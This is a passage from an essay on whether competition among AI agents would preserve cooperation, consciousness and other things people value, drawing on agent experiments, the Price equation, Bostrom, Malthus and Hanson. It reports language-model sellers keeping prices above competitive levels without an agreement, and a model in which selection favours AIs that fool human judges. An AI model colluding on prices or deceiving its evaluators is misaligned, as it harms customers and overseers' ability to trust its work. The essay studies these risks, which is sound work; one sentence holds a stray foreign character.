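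The sellers charged more than the competitive price even before they had advice. The advice did not significantly raise their total profit, but it made prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to what a monopoly would earn from its product. The behaviour carried over to new markets. Some of the advice was to avoid matching the rival's price exactly, and to "ratchet" upwards when that price rose, keeping a steady discount. If both sellers follow such advice, prices can rise without an agreement between them.

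Again, nobody selected among agents. The design also made coordination easier than it would be between strangers, because both sellers had the same adviser, whose goal was to increase total profit. Rival companies seldom share an adviser, but they might buy the same pricing software.

### Does selection favour cooperation?

Two sellers that keep prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. In other situations, everyone affected gains from cooperation, and an optimist could hope that selection would favour it. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early test of this, using models that are now old.

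Twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone gains if all agents give generously, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. Agents never met the same partner twice. Before giving, a donor could see how generous the recipient had been in its last turn as donor, so a generous agent could receive more from later donors. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

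This setup combines selection with learning, and the result depended on the model. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs some initial generosity for its wealth to grow, though five runs are too few to be sure.

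In a further experiment, donors could spend some of their own resources to destroy some of a recipient's. Having this option helped populations of Claude agents, which hardly ever used it. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

The strategies became more complicated with all three models, even GPT-4o, whose agents became less generous. One of Claude's first strategies gave 40% initially and then roughly copied the generosity of others. By the tenth generation, a strategy could contain weighted averages, upper and lower limits, random adjustments and a bonus for "the final 14% of rounds". That bonus added complexity but could never take effect, because agents never knew how many rounds were left.

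Selection may not have caused the rise in cooperation either. Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Each model may have tended to revise strategies in one direction. Vallinder and Hughes did not run a control without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues later added one to their own experiment for this reason.

### Newer models

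*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not tested whether cooperative behavior persists across one company's successive models. Two other 2026 studies tested newer models under selection, and their results at first appear to conflict.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games about shared resources. Half the requests asked for a strategy that served the group, and half for a selfish one. The models turned the strategies into short programs, which the researchers used to simulate 512 users over 2,000 generations. In each generation, users compared results with a random peer and sometimes copied the peer's choice of model and attitude (group-serving or selfish).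 Selection was fairly mild, since a user copied an equally successful peer half the time and a far more successful one at most 73% of the time.

Group size made a large difference. In the table, 0% is the lowest possible total score in the game and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
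| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the public-good game, the group's contributions double in value and everyone gets an equal share. A contributor gets back half of what it gave in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64, so contributing is a much greater sacrifice in the larger group. Chance also helps small groups, because they are more likely to consist entirely of users who want to serve the group. Such groups do well and others copy them. If half of all users want to serve the group, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users, but almost no group of 64 will.

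Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful result in *CoopEval*. They matched six models against one another in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. When the models played only once, all the recent ones defected nearly every time. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

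The researchers then changed the rules. In one version, the same players met repeatedly. In others, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan was public, or sign contracts to pay each other for cooperating. To add selection, they calculated how each model's share of a population would change over 1,000 steps if higher-scoring models spread, but they did not breed any new agents. The table gives the average score, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

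| Rules | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Play once | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Repeating the game changes what a selfish player should do. In this study there was always an 80% chance of another round, so a match lasted five rounds on average. Suppose your opponent cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the match. If you always cooperate, you get 2 points per round, or 10 on average. If you always defect, you get 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 7 on average. The models' written reasoning suggests that they usually cooperated for reasons like this rather than out of concern for others.

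The two studies' results are consistent if we consider what the agents could observe. Willis and colleagues also had their agents play for 20 rounds, but each agent learned only how many others had cooperated. In a group of 64, it could not single out the free riders, and withholding its own contribution would punish everyone. Tewolde and colleagues used groups of two or three. When agents instead got new partners every round, along with records of those partners' past behaviour, the average score dropped to 32%. It dropped to 23% when the records also covered the partners' earlier partners.

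So selection can strengthen cooperation or destroy it, depending on the rules. This only partly supports the optimistic claim, because the researchers supplied the rules that worked. Contracts need someone to enforce them, and mediators need someone to hold them to their published plans. Repeated play needs no enforcer, but agents might avoid it by changing their names or leaving after they cheat.

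### Agents without an assigned goal

All these experiments gave agents a task or told them what to maximise. *TerraLingua*, from March 2026, comes closer to the open-ended setting that optimists have in mind. Its agents live on a grid where food is limited and lives are short. They can move, trade energy, send messages and reproduce, but nobody gives them an objective beyond that world. They can also write texts that stay on the grid after they die, where later agents can read and change them. One agent, which ran on GPT-5.1, wrote that these texts preserve what would otherwise be forgotten.

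The populations developed cooperative norms, divided up work and tried to set up forms of government. Their texts formed branching family trees, as later agents built on what earlier agents had written. Outcomes differed between runs, and the researchers could trace some of the differences to particular inventions.

Selection is possible in this world because agents need resources to survive and reproduce. But the underlying models never change, so anything that accumulates over many generations must accumulate mainly in the texts. The findings suggest that this cultural evolution depends on the texts being permanent.

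These results are weaker evidence that competition creates social complexity from nothing. Language models learn from extensive human writing about laws, trade and government, so an agent that proposes a council may be repeating an old human idea. The observer that identified the norms and institutions was also a language model, and it might have read familiar human patterns into ambiguous behaviour. A stronger sign of open-endedness would be an institution that helped the agents survive and had no obvious human precedent.

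## When does selection favour what people value?

In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic markets, selection destroyed accuracy when agents paid for every token, even though correct answers would have been just as useful to customers. The same could happen to kindness, play or consciousness. Competition would preserve them only if agents with them left at least as many copies as agents without them. The Price equation, which Hendrycks used to show that his argument did not depend on biology, expresses this condition exactly.

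### The Price equation as a condition

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, measures fitness relative to the population's average, which shortens the equation to:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Let z be the share of resources an agent spends on things that are good in themselves, w its relative fitness, and Δz the difference in z between the agent and its copies. As before, the covariance measures selection. The other term measures what Gardner calls transmission, the change in z between agents and their copies.

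If copies keep the values of the agents they came from, the transmission term is zero. Only selection is left, and it has two parts:

Cov(w, z) = β × Var(z)

Var(z) measures how much agents differ in z and cannot be negative. β is the slope of the best-fit straight line when fitness is plotted against z. So selection raises average value only if agents differ in how much value they produce and those that produce more tend to leave more copies.

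Gardner stresses that the equation follows from definitions and makes no predictions. Its critics compare it to a footballer who explains that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that someone learning the game needs to know that. The equation shows that we need to find out whether kind agents will leave more copies, though it can't be used to predict whether they will.

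A valuable trait can spread without causing an agent's success, if successful agents tend to have it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for language models, treating a model's possible answers as the population and training as the process that makes some of them more common. They first tested a toy version with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, rewarding only the quality of an answer. A trait that earned no reward still spread if good answers tended to have it, and declined if bad answers did. They then trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic questions that included a user's hint, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely matched the change in how much wrong hints swayed the model.

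Something valuable could spread in this way, as a by-product of something useful, but selection would preserve it only as long as the two stayed linked. Pilgrim and colleagues found a link between accuracy and long answers in all their conditions, including the one without selection, and concluded that the link came from the model. A model that could multiply large numbers without writing out its working might not show this link.

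### A shrinking share of a growing total

Suppose half of all wealth belongs to spenders, agents that spend 10% of their resources on things good in themselves and grow by 8% a period. The other half belongs to savers, which spend nothing on such things and grow by 10%. Average spending starts at 5%.

Total wealth grows by 9% in the first period, so the spenders' relative fitness is 1.08/1.09, or about 0.991, and the savers' is about 1.009. The slope β is therefore about −0.00183 per percentage point of spending. Multiplying it by the variance in spending, which is 25, gives a change of about −0.046 percentage points, so average spending falls from 5% to about 4.95%.

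| | Start | After 1 period | After 250 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spenders' share of all wealth | 50% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Average spending on good things | 5% | 4.95% | 0.1% |
| Spenders' own wealth (start = 1) | 1 | 1.08 | about 230 million |

The spenders' share of the total has fallen almost to zero, but they spend 230 million times as much on good things as they did at the start. The Price equation describes averages, which can fall sharply even when the total grows enormously.

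Bostrom uses "eudaemonic" for agents that, like the spenders, keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. He distinguishes two senses in which others could outcompete them. They might lose their resources and die out, as usually happens when one kind of organism outcompetes another. Or they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling. He doubts they could protect their property from fitter rivals forever, but he thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if they could, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

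How bad the second outcome is depends on whether the savers take anything that the spenders could have used. In the example they take nothing, so the spenders would be exactly as rich if the savers had never existed. But if total wealth were fixed and the shares changed in the same way, the spenders' wealth would fall by 98%, and so would spending on good things. Bostrom's verdict fits a universe where both groups are competing for limited resources. He accepts that agents without valuable lives could do good on balance if they added enough to the total.

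The transmission term could also keep average spending from falling. If about 0.9% of the savers' wealth passed to agents with the spenders' values each period, because some savers changed their minds or left their wealth to spenders, the average would stay at 5%. But spenders could also become savers, which would speed up the decline.

### What Fisher's theorem allows

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord use Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem to argue for free competition, and they take the theorem to be about the change in a population's average fitness. Fisher's own claim was narrower and covers only the part of that change that selection causes directly. As Gardner (2017) quotes it in *The purpose of adaptation*, "the increase of average fitness of the population ascribable to natural selection" equals the genetic variance in fitness. The theorem follows from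 the Price equation if z is fitness itself.

The example of the spenders and savers shows that a rise in fitness need not be progress. Their growth factors have a mean of 1.09 and a variance of 0.0001, so selection raises the mean by 0.0001/1.09, or about 0.00009. Average spending on good things falls over the same period.

Average fitness need not rise either. Gardner gives the example of a population in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours but make life worse for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a selfless agent leaves 3 − 2p copies and a selfish one leaves 4 − 2p, where p is the share of agents that are selfish. If half are selfish, the two types leave 2 and 3 copies, an average of 2.5. In the next generation 60% are selfish. If each type still left the same number of copies, the average would rise to 2.6, exactly as the theorem requires. But each agent now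 has more selfish neighbours and leaves 0.2 fewer copies, so the average falls to 2.4. Eventually every agent is selfish and leaves 2 copies, although each would leave 3 in a wholly selfless population.

Fisher called such losses "deterioration of the environment" and thought that evolution in other species probably contributed more to them than changes in climate did. According to *Host–parasite coevolution*, he expected these losses to cancel the gains from selection and keep the general level of adaptation nearly constant. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, gives a formula for the whole change, with terms for crowding, new mutations and selection against extremes as well as the deteriorating environment.

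Self-designing AIs complicate this further, because they can produce descendants quite unlike themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models AIs that design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Fitness can fall towards zero in this model, because successors aren't guaranteed to be better than their designers. But it converges on the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of exact copies of itself.

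Even then, people may not get what they want. If an AI's usefulness to people is correlated with its fitness and cannot fall below some floor, usefulness settles at whatever level goes with maximum fitness. Without a floor, the result can be catastrophic even at maximum fitness. And if real ability and fooling human judges both add to fitness, selection favours both. The paper suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. That would help against deception, but an objective test, such as the token charge in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, still selects only for what it measures.

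### Did competition make people kind?

Beren Millidge argues that competition can favour good values because it produced ours. Our ancestors evolved under fierce competition and became a species that makes friends, plays and cares about fairness. He thinks anyone who expects competition to eliminate such values has to explain why it created them.

His own explanation is that a group that works together can defeat individuals who fight one another, so selection favours whatever holds groups together. Friends help each other in trouble. Play and curiosity lead an animal to explore and learn. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. He sees similar drives in many other mammals. Human societies then built ideas such as duty, justice and charity on top of these drives, and taught those ideas to each generation because they kept people cooperating.

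Millidge also doubts that one ruthless type would take over. Plankton compete for scarce resources in a fairly uniform ocean, yet many species persist. When one type becomes common, others gain by evolving to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage. This process, called frequency-dependent selection, explains why competition can preserve a variety of competitors, though it doesn't ensure that they are good.

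He expects cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions:

- Agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- Both sides can gain from dealing with each other.
- Agents meet repeatedly, remember what others did and care about their reputations.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- Cheating is possible, so agents need norms against it.
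- They cannot work out in every case whether cheating would pay.

An example illustrates the last condition. Suppose a theft gains an agent 1 unit and getting caught loses it 10. Half of all opportunities carry a 5% chance of getting caught, and half carry a 50% chance. The safer thefts gain 0.5 on average, and the riskier ones lose 4. An agent that cannot tell them apart does best by following a rule never to steal, because taking every opportunity would lose 1.75 on average. An agent that can tell them apart does better by taking only the safer opportunities.

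Millidge is unsure whether AIs would meet these conditions. Some might be far more powerful than the rest, although he points out that an AI stronger than any single rival could still be weaker than all of them combined. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have little to trade with one that wanted only staplers. Agents that could merge would not need to bargain. AIs might have enough computing power to calculate the best moment to cheat, and would then have no use for moral rules. They might also be able to read each other's internal states, which would make cheating almost impossible and so increase cooperation. But many human values exist to deal with cheating, and these agents would not need them.

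Millidge's argument shows that competition can produce valuable traits, and AI agents would not have to evolve them from nothing, since language models learn about human values from text. But the argument explains cooperation better than kindness. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated when repeated play made it profitable, and their written reasoning was mostly about the payoffs. In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith allows that competition might reward cooperation, but doubts that it rewards being nice to the weak. If AIs became far more capable than people, people would be the weak, and Millidge's condition of roughly equal power would not hold between AIs and people.

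Competition also produced cruelty and war, so the history of human values shows that selection sometimes favours good traits, but not that it favours them on balance.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom's two scenarios describe what could happen if β became negative, meaning that agents with valuable lives left fewer copies. Both begin with uploads, people who have copied their minds into computers and can duplicate themselves at will.

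In the first, uploads find that specialists can do parts of their thinking more cheaply. One upload stops doing arithmetic because it can rent an arithmetic module. Others hire modules to put their thoughts into words, and eventually to make their personal decisions. Modules that follow a common standard spread because they work with more partners. An upload that still does its own thinking slowly loses ground to more efficient rivals. The result could be what Bostrom calls an uninhabited society, with structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything today but nobody whose welfare matters.

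Something similar happened to *Prochlorococcus*, which lost a protective gene because neighbouring microbes provided the protection. But an upload that gave up functions this way might also stop being conscious.

Bostrom admits that outsourcing might stop well short of this. If modules for mathematics, language and decisions have to fit one another closely, the most efficient unit might be about as complex as a human mind. He sees no strong reason to expect that, because human minds suit the limits of brains, whereas computers can copy modules freely and connect them at high speed. The evidence from today's AI agents is mixed, since a single language model handles both language and planning but often calls a separate program for arithmetic.

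In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love, games and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but future competition might reward only endless repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

The workers need not be miserable. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that we should consider how the workers would feel, not how we would feel if we worked constantly and never saw our families. Selection might favour workers who loved their work. Someone who values only pleasant experience could then think the outcome good, though anyone who also values friendship, knowledge or beauty would still see a great loss.

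### Could art and play survive as display?

People and animals do many things that seem useless, even where competition is fierce. The male long-tailed widowbird has tail feathers about half a metre long, more than three times the length of its wing. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which Andersson trimmed the tails of some males and glued extra feathers to others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully.

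One explanation for such traits is that they are hard-to-fake signals of health, because only a healthy bird can grow and carry an extravagant tail. Jokes, poetry and parties may also advertise qualities that others cannot see directly, such as intelligence or wealth. If future agents also needed to show such qualities, selection might preserve art and play, and perhaps the conscious minds that produce them.

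Bostrom cannot rule this out but gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and digital minds could reproduce by copying themselves. Second, signals that use fewer resources may become available. A bank deciding on a loan looks at statements and property deeds, not at the customer's watch, and an auditor who could inspect a digital mind directly might make display unnecessary. Third, many displays that use up resources are not worth having for their own sake. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, for example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of their own wealth.

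The argument about auditors is weaker for qualities that are hard to measure. An auditor can更 easily confirm how much money an agent has than predict whether it will have good ideas, so a composer may still have to prove her talent by composing. But selection would preserve composing only as long as customers wanted music or the talent behind it, whether or not the composer enjoyed the work.

### Would consciousness survive?

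On many views of welfare, nothing can be good or bad for a being that has no experiences. Carlsmith describes the fear that competition would replace conscious workers with ones that do the same job more efficiently without experiencing anything.

He also takes the opposite possibility seriously. Consciousness might come with being an intelligent agent that can examine its own thoughts and has a model of itself and the world. In that case competition could not remove it without removing abilities that agents need. Carlsmith regards the question as open. The Price equation separates the cases:

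| How consciousness relates to ability | What selection would do |
|---|---|
| Capable minds cannot lack it | Keep it as a by-product |
| Capable minds can lack it, but it helps them compete | Favour it |
| Capable minds can lack it, and it uses up resources for no benefit | Remove it |
| Capable minds can lack it, and it makes no difference to fitness | Neither keep it nor remove it |

Verdon and Bayeslord write as if two of these cases were true at once. If advanced intelligence always brought consciousness, as they suppose, there would be no advanced "zombies" for conscious minds to defeat. If it did not, they would need to explain how consciousness helps an agent compete, and they only assert that it does.

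Consciousness has persisted in our lineage despite long selection on brains, which use a lot of energy, so it probably helps brains do something useful or comes with something that does. But on a computer, an unconscious process might do the same job with fewer resources.

Redesign could matter more than selection. *Qualia & Natural Selection* (2025), which applies the Price equation to consciousness, points out that what selection has built is no longer stable when the transmission term is much larger than the selection term. Engineers who redesign AI systems might remove consciousness in a single generation, or create it, without knowing, because there is no agreed test for it.

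Even if consciousness survived, other good things might not. Carlsmith considers the hope that pleasure would survive because it comes from getting what one wants, and that beauty would survive because it is just good function. But missiles can function well, and he doesn't find them very beautiful. He thinks a future of unrestrained competition might be like nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling.

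### Does selection produce more suffering than enjoyment?

In a 1995 paper on welfare biology, the study of how well wild animals' lives go, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that evolution should produce more suffering than enjoyment, a conclusion he called the Buddhist Premise. His reason was that far more animals fail to reproduce than succeed. He assumed that enjoyment rewards behaviour that leads to reproduction, that suffering punishes failure, and that both feelings use up resources, with each extra unit of resources producing less feeling than the last.

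Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in the mathematics. In the model, selection maximises the difference in feeling between success and failure on a limited budget. When failure is common, intense suffering uses up a lot of the budget, so each failure hurts less. The total can come out either way, depending on how quickly feeling levels off as resources increase. Suppose nine animals fail for each one that succeeds:

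| Feeling grows with | Enjoyment of one success compared with suffering of one failure | Total balance |
|---|---|---|
| The cube root of resources | 3 times as strong | Suffering is 3 times enjoyment |
| The square root of resources | 9 times as strong | Equal |
| Resources to the power 2/3 | 81 times as strong | Enjoyment is 9 times suffering |

All three rows satisfy Ng's original assumption of diminishing returns. In general, suffering dominates if the square of the function levels off, and nobody knows whether it does. With a logarithmic function, Groff and Ng found that the balance might shift further towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences. A higher rate of failure could raise or lower average welfare.

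The correction does not show that most animals have good lives. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Groff called the model very speculative and said it does not affect a simpler argument: in many species nearly all the young die soon after birth, which seems to leave little time for enjoyment. *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) disputes that argument too, denying that having many short-lived young necessarily leads to much suffering and arguing that good lives among the survivors can outweigh any suffering that occurs.

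*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026) questions the idea that frequent suffering should be mild. The idea may hold for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little by protecting an injured leg. Most baby sea turtles also die young, but those that survive may live for 50 to 80 years, so baby turtles need a working sense of pain from the start. Hunger cannot fade just because it is frequent, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food.

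The essay also points out that selection can remove pleasant feelings and leave painful ones. An animal with arthritis or internal parasites can suffer for years and still have offspring, but one that felt constant bliss would probably neglect to eat or to avoid danger. If AI agents had feelings that drove their behaviour, competition might likewise remove any contentment that made them idle and leave any distress that did not slow their work.

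## Would competition for resources wear away everything but growth?

In the example of the spenders and savers, the spenders' share of all wealth fell to 1%, but they still became 230 million times richer because nothing limited the total. In reality, resources run out, and agents that use energy or computing power for anything except growth might then lose what they already have, as well as their share of anything new.

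### From plenty to subsistence

The English economist Thomas Malthus described this problem in 1798. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) gives a simplified version in which population grows exponentially while the resources that sustain it grow only linearly, so population eventually outgrows them. Malthus thought that higher wages would let more of workers' children survive, and the extra workers would drive wages back down. In a Malthusian condition, the average member of the population has only enough to survive and be replaced.

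Both population and living standards have risen over the last two centuries, which seems to contradict Malthus, but Bostrom thinks this is temporary. Incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Population has grown more slowly partly because most people do not want as many children as they could have. A man who did, for example, would spend his time donating to sperm banks. Human reproduction is also slow, since a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes about 15 years to mature. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because our desires evolved in different conditions and do not maximise our offspring today.

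Digital minds could escape both limits. A copy is mature as soon as it starts running, and Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double within days. Even if most of them didn't want to multiply, the few that did would soon outnumber the rest.

Suppose each AI starts with an income 100 times what it needs to keep running. Total output doubles every year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, but the number of AIs doubles every month.

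| Months | Number of AIs | Total output | Income per AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 119 | 15 |
| 6 | 64 | 141 | 2.2 |
| 7.25 | 152 | 152 | 1 |

After t months, income per AI is 100 × 2<sup>t/12</sup>/2<sup>t</sup>, which falls to 1, the amount each AI needs, when t is about 7.2. Even if each AI started with 10,000 times what it needed, income per AI would fall to that level in about 14 months. Bostrom adds that a government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income but let uploads copy themselves freely would very quickly go bankrupt.

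### What the result depends on

The example assumes that copying an AI is nearly free. That is true of copying the file, but each copy also needs a computer to run on, and computers take time to build. If the number of AIs could double only every two years while output doubled every year, income per AI would rise. The result requires the AI population to grow faster than output, whatever the exact rates.

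It also assumes that nobody limits reproduction. The AIs would not need to want offspring, because a company would start another copy of its AI whenever the copy could earn more than it cost to run. Competing companies would keep adding copies until the last one only just paid for itself. The copies would then be at subsistence, but the owners of the computers might not be. If the owners took half of all output, the AIs would reach subsistence about a month sooner, and the owners could stay rich as long as they kept their property and did not multiply too.

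Finally, resources have to be scarce. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would gain resources more slowly than an exponentially growing population would use them. Between its 1,000th and 2,000th years, the volume it could reach would grow eightfold, while a population that doubled only once a century would grow about a thousandfold. Better technology cannot close this gap forever either. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi, a researcher, argues that the laws of nature probably set a best way to do most tasks, so growth from better methods must eventually slow.

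Human beings could also return to subsistence, but the case for this is weaker. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control and averaged nine children per woman. Groups like this could in time make up most of humanity if their children kept the same customs. But if 80% of the children left, each couple would have only 1.8 children who stayed, and the group would shrink. Assadi regards the question as open.

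### The trap called Moloch

The blogger Scott Alexander calls competition that forces everyone to give up something they value "Moloch", after a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. He imagines rats that arrive on an island full of food and spend their spare time on art. They multiply until food runs short. Rats that give up art to look for food then survive a little more often, and eventually no rat makes art. The survivors are no better fed than their ancestors, because they too multiply until food is scarce.

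Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the spread of farming as a real example. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and took over most of their land, even though early farmers were less healthy and worse fed. Almost nobody would have chosen this result, and no one had the power to choose it for humanity. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition brings about in this way.

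But farming also led to cities, science and the wealth that many people have today, so a loss of this kind need not be permanent. Assadi replies that new technology kept changing which ways of life were competitive. If technology stops improving, whatever is most competitive at that point could remain dominant indefinitely. He also thinks rapid change now protects uncompetitive practices, because selection has too little time to remove them.

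Alexander lists four things that have kept competition from destroying everything people value:

- Spare resources let people do things that don't help them compete.
- Workers have physical limits, so an employer who never lets them rest gets less work out of them.
- Companies and politicians compete partly by giving people what they want.
- Laws, customs and agreements forbid some ways of winning.

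He expects technology to weaken the first three. AI workers need no rest, and companies have little reason to please people who have no money or useful labour to offer.

*Moloch and multi-level selection* summarises a rebuttal by another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, who points out that life is pretty good and the worst Malthusian scenarios have not happened. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks competition always destroys value quickly, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who also expects life to be good while population grows more slowly than output.

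### Slack

In a later essay, *Studies On Slack*, Alexander argues that the harshest competition doesn't even produce the strongest competitors. He imagines eyeless animals that would need three new parts in order to see. Each part requires an animal to eat 1% more food, and none is useful without the other two. If the least efficient animals always die, no lineage keeps the first part long enough to gain the second. Eyes can evolve only if something relaxes the competition, such as isolation on an island or a disaster that leaves land empty. Alexander calls this relief slack and thinks evolution works best with a mixture of competition and slack.

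A commenter objects that slack gives a population no direction. If 1,000 mutations are possible at each step, the chance of drifting into the right three in the right order is one in a billion. The Avida experiments support both the case for slack and this objection. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, the step just before EQU cut the program's fitness by more than half, so stricter competition might have ended the lineage. But when only EQU earned a reward, no population evolved it, because no intermediate rewards guided the programs toward it.

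An animal can't decide to compete less, because its rivals would outbreed it. Alexander thinks slack can come from competition at a higher level. Universities compete for reputation, for example, and one that gives its researchers permanent jobs may win by letting them spend years on a difficult problem. This kind of slack survives because it eventually makes the group stronger, so it would protect music or friendship only if they did too. Slack from luck, such as finding an empty island, can protect anything, but only until the population fills the island.

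### Could life at subsistence be good?

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that digital minds would probably live near subsistence. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy of "ems", human minds scanned and run on computers. He argues that their lives could still be worth living. He calls the present the "dreamtime", a brief period in which people are rich enough to hold beliefs and follow customs that don't help them survive.

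For a digital mind, a subsistence income is just enough to pay for the computing power and electricity it needs to keep running and be replaced. Living on that income need not involve hunger, cold or disease, which cause much of the misery of human poverty. In the table above, one AI with 100 times what it needs becomes 152 AIs that each have just enough. Someone who adds up the welfare of everyone who exists might prefer the 152, provided their lives were at all good.

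But a mind at subsistence has no resources to spare for anything that doesn't earn back what it uses. Its life could be good only if the good things came with the work, as enjoyment does for a worker who likes the job, or made the work more productive, as rest does for people. Like the lives of Bostrom's workers who do nothing but work, such a life could be pleasant and still lack most of what people care about.

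Asking the ems would not settle the question either. Assadi expects that whoever lives in the future will probably think their world is reasonable, because many things work better when those involved want them that way. Selection would tend to produce minds that approved of their circumstances whether or not their lives were good, so their approval would be weak evidence. Assadi notes that writers disagree about how good an evolutionary future would be, and leaves the question open.

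### Does diversity protect value?

Millidge points out that plankton stay diverse under Malthusian conditions, partly through frequency-dependent selection. This suggests that harsh competition need not leave only one type of agent. He adds that no organism can be best at everything, because using energy for one ability leaves less for others. He also says that each new species creates opportunities for more. Carlsmith doubts that competitors can be ranked on one scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

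This is a good answer to the fear of a uniform future. Carlsmith suggests that people dislike the idea of a universe full of paperclips partly because it is repetitive, and that an ecosystem of constantly changing competitors might at least be interesting. But an economy can keep many ways of making a living and still lose whatever made them worthwhile.

Suppose AI agents work as either translators or bookkeepers, and each agent leaves fewer copies of itself as its job becomes more crowded. If p is the share of agents that are translators, each translator leaves 1.3 − 0.4p copies. The bookkeepers also use some of their resources to make music, so each leaves 1.2 − 0.4(1 − p). When the two groups are equal in size, each translator leaves 1.1 copies and each bookkeeper 1.0. Translators therefore become more common until they make up 62.5% of the population. At that point agents of both types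 leave 1.05 copies each, so the bookkeepers survive and continue to make music.

Now suppose one bookkeeper stops making music. It has the same customers as the other bookkeepers and is equally affected by crowding, but it always leaves 0.1 more copies than they do. Its descendants replace the musical bookkeepers, and the population settles at half translators and half bookkeepers. The population is at least as diverse as before, but it no longer makes music.

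Music would have survived through frequency-dependent selection if musicians had their own market, where music became more profitable as it became rarer.

### Races that every side would rather avoid

Carlsmith thinks discussions of Moloch often confuse two problems. Competition can leave everyone worse off than they could have been, and it can favour agents with bad values even if nothing is wasted.

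His main example of the first comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). Hanson imagines colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony grows and then launches "seeds" towards stars further out. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, the colonists at the frontier will eventually be those whose strategy sustains the highest average speed. *The Great Filter*, also by Hanson, adds that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long in one place or choose not to multiply will be outnumbered.

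Suppose two civilisations compete for 100 units of unclaimed resources, and either can burn 20% of what it captures to expand faster. If only one does, it captures 90 units.

| Who burns resources for speed? | Your territory | What you have left to use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 50 | 40 |
| Only you | 90 | 72 |
| Only your rival | 10 | 10 |

Whatever your rival does, you end up with more by burning. But if you both burn, each of you has 40 units left instead of 50. So you would both gain from an agreement not to race, if each could trust the other to keep it.

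The waste might be smaller than Hanson fears. *Space races* notes that his colonists make short journeys, so selection has many generations to act. Colonists who sent probes over very long distances would have far fewer generations, and competition between them might lead to different strategies.

Agreements do not always need a government. Assadi describes fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who agreed in the 1970s to limit the number of licences. They drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. They enforced the rules themselves.

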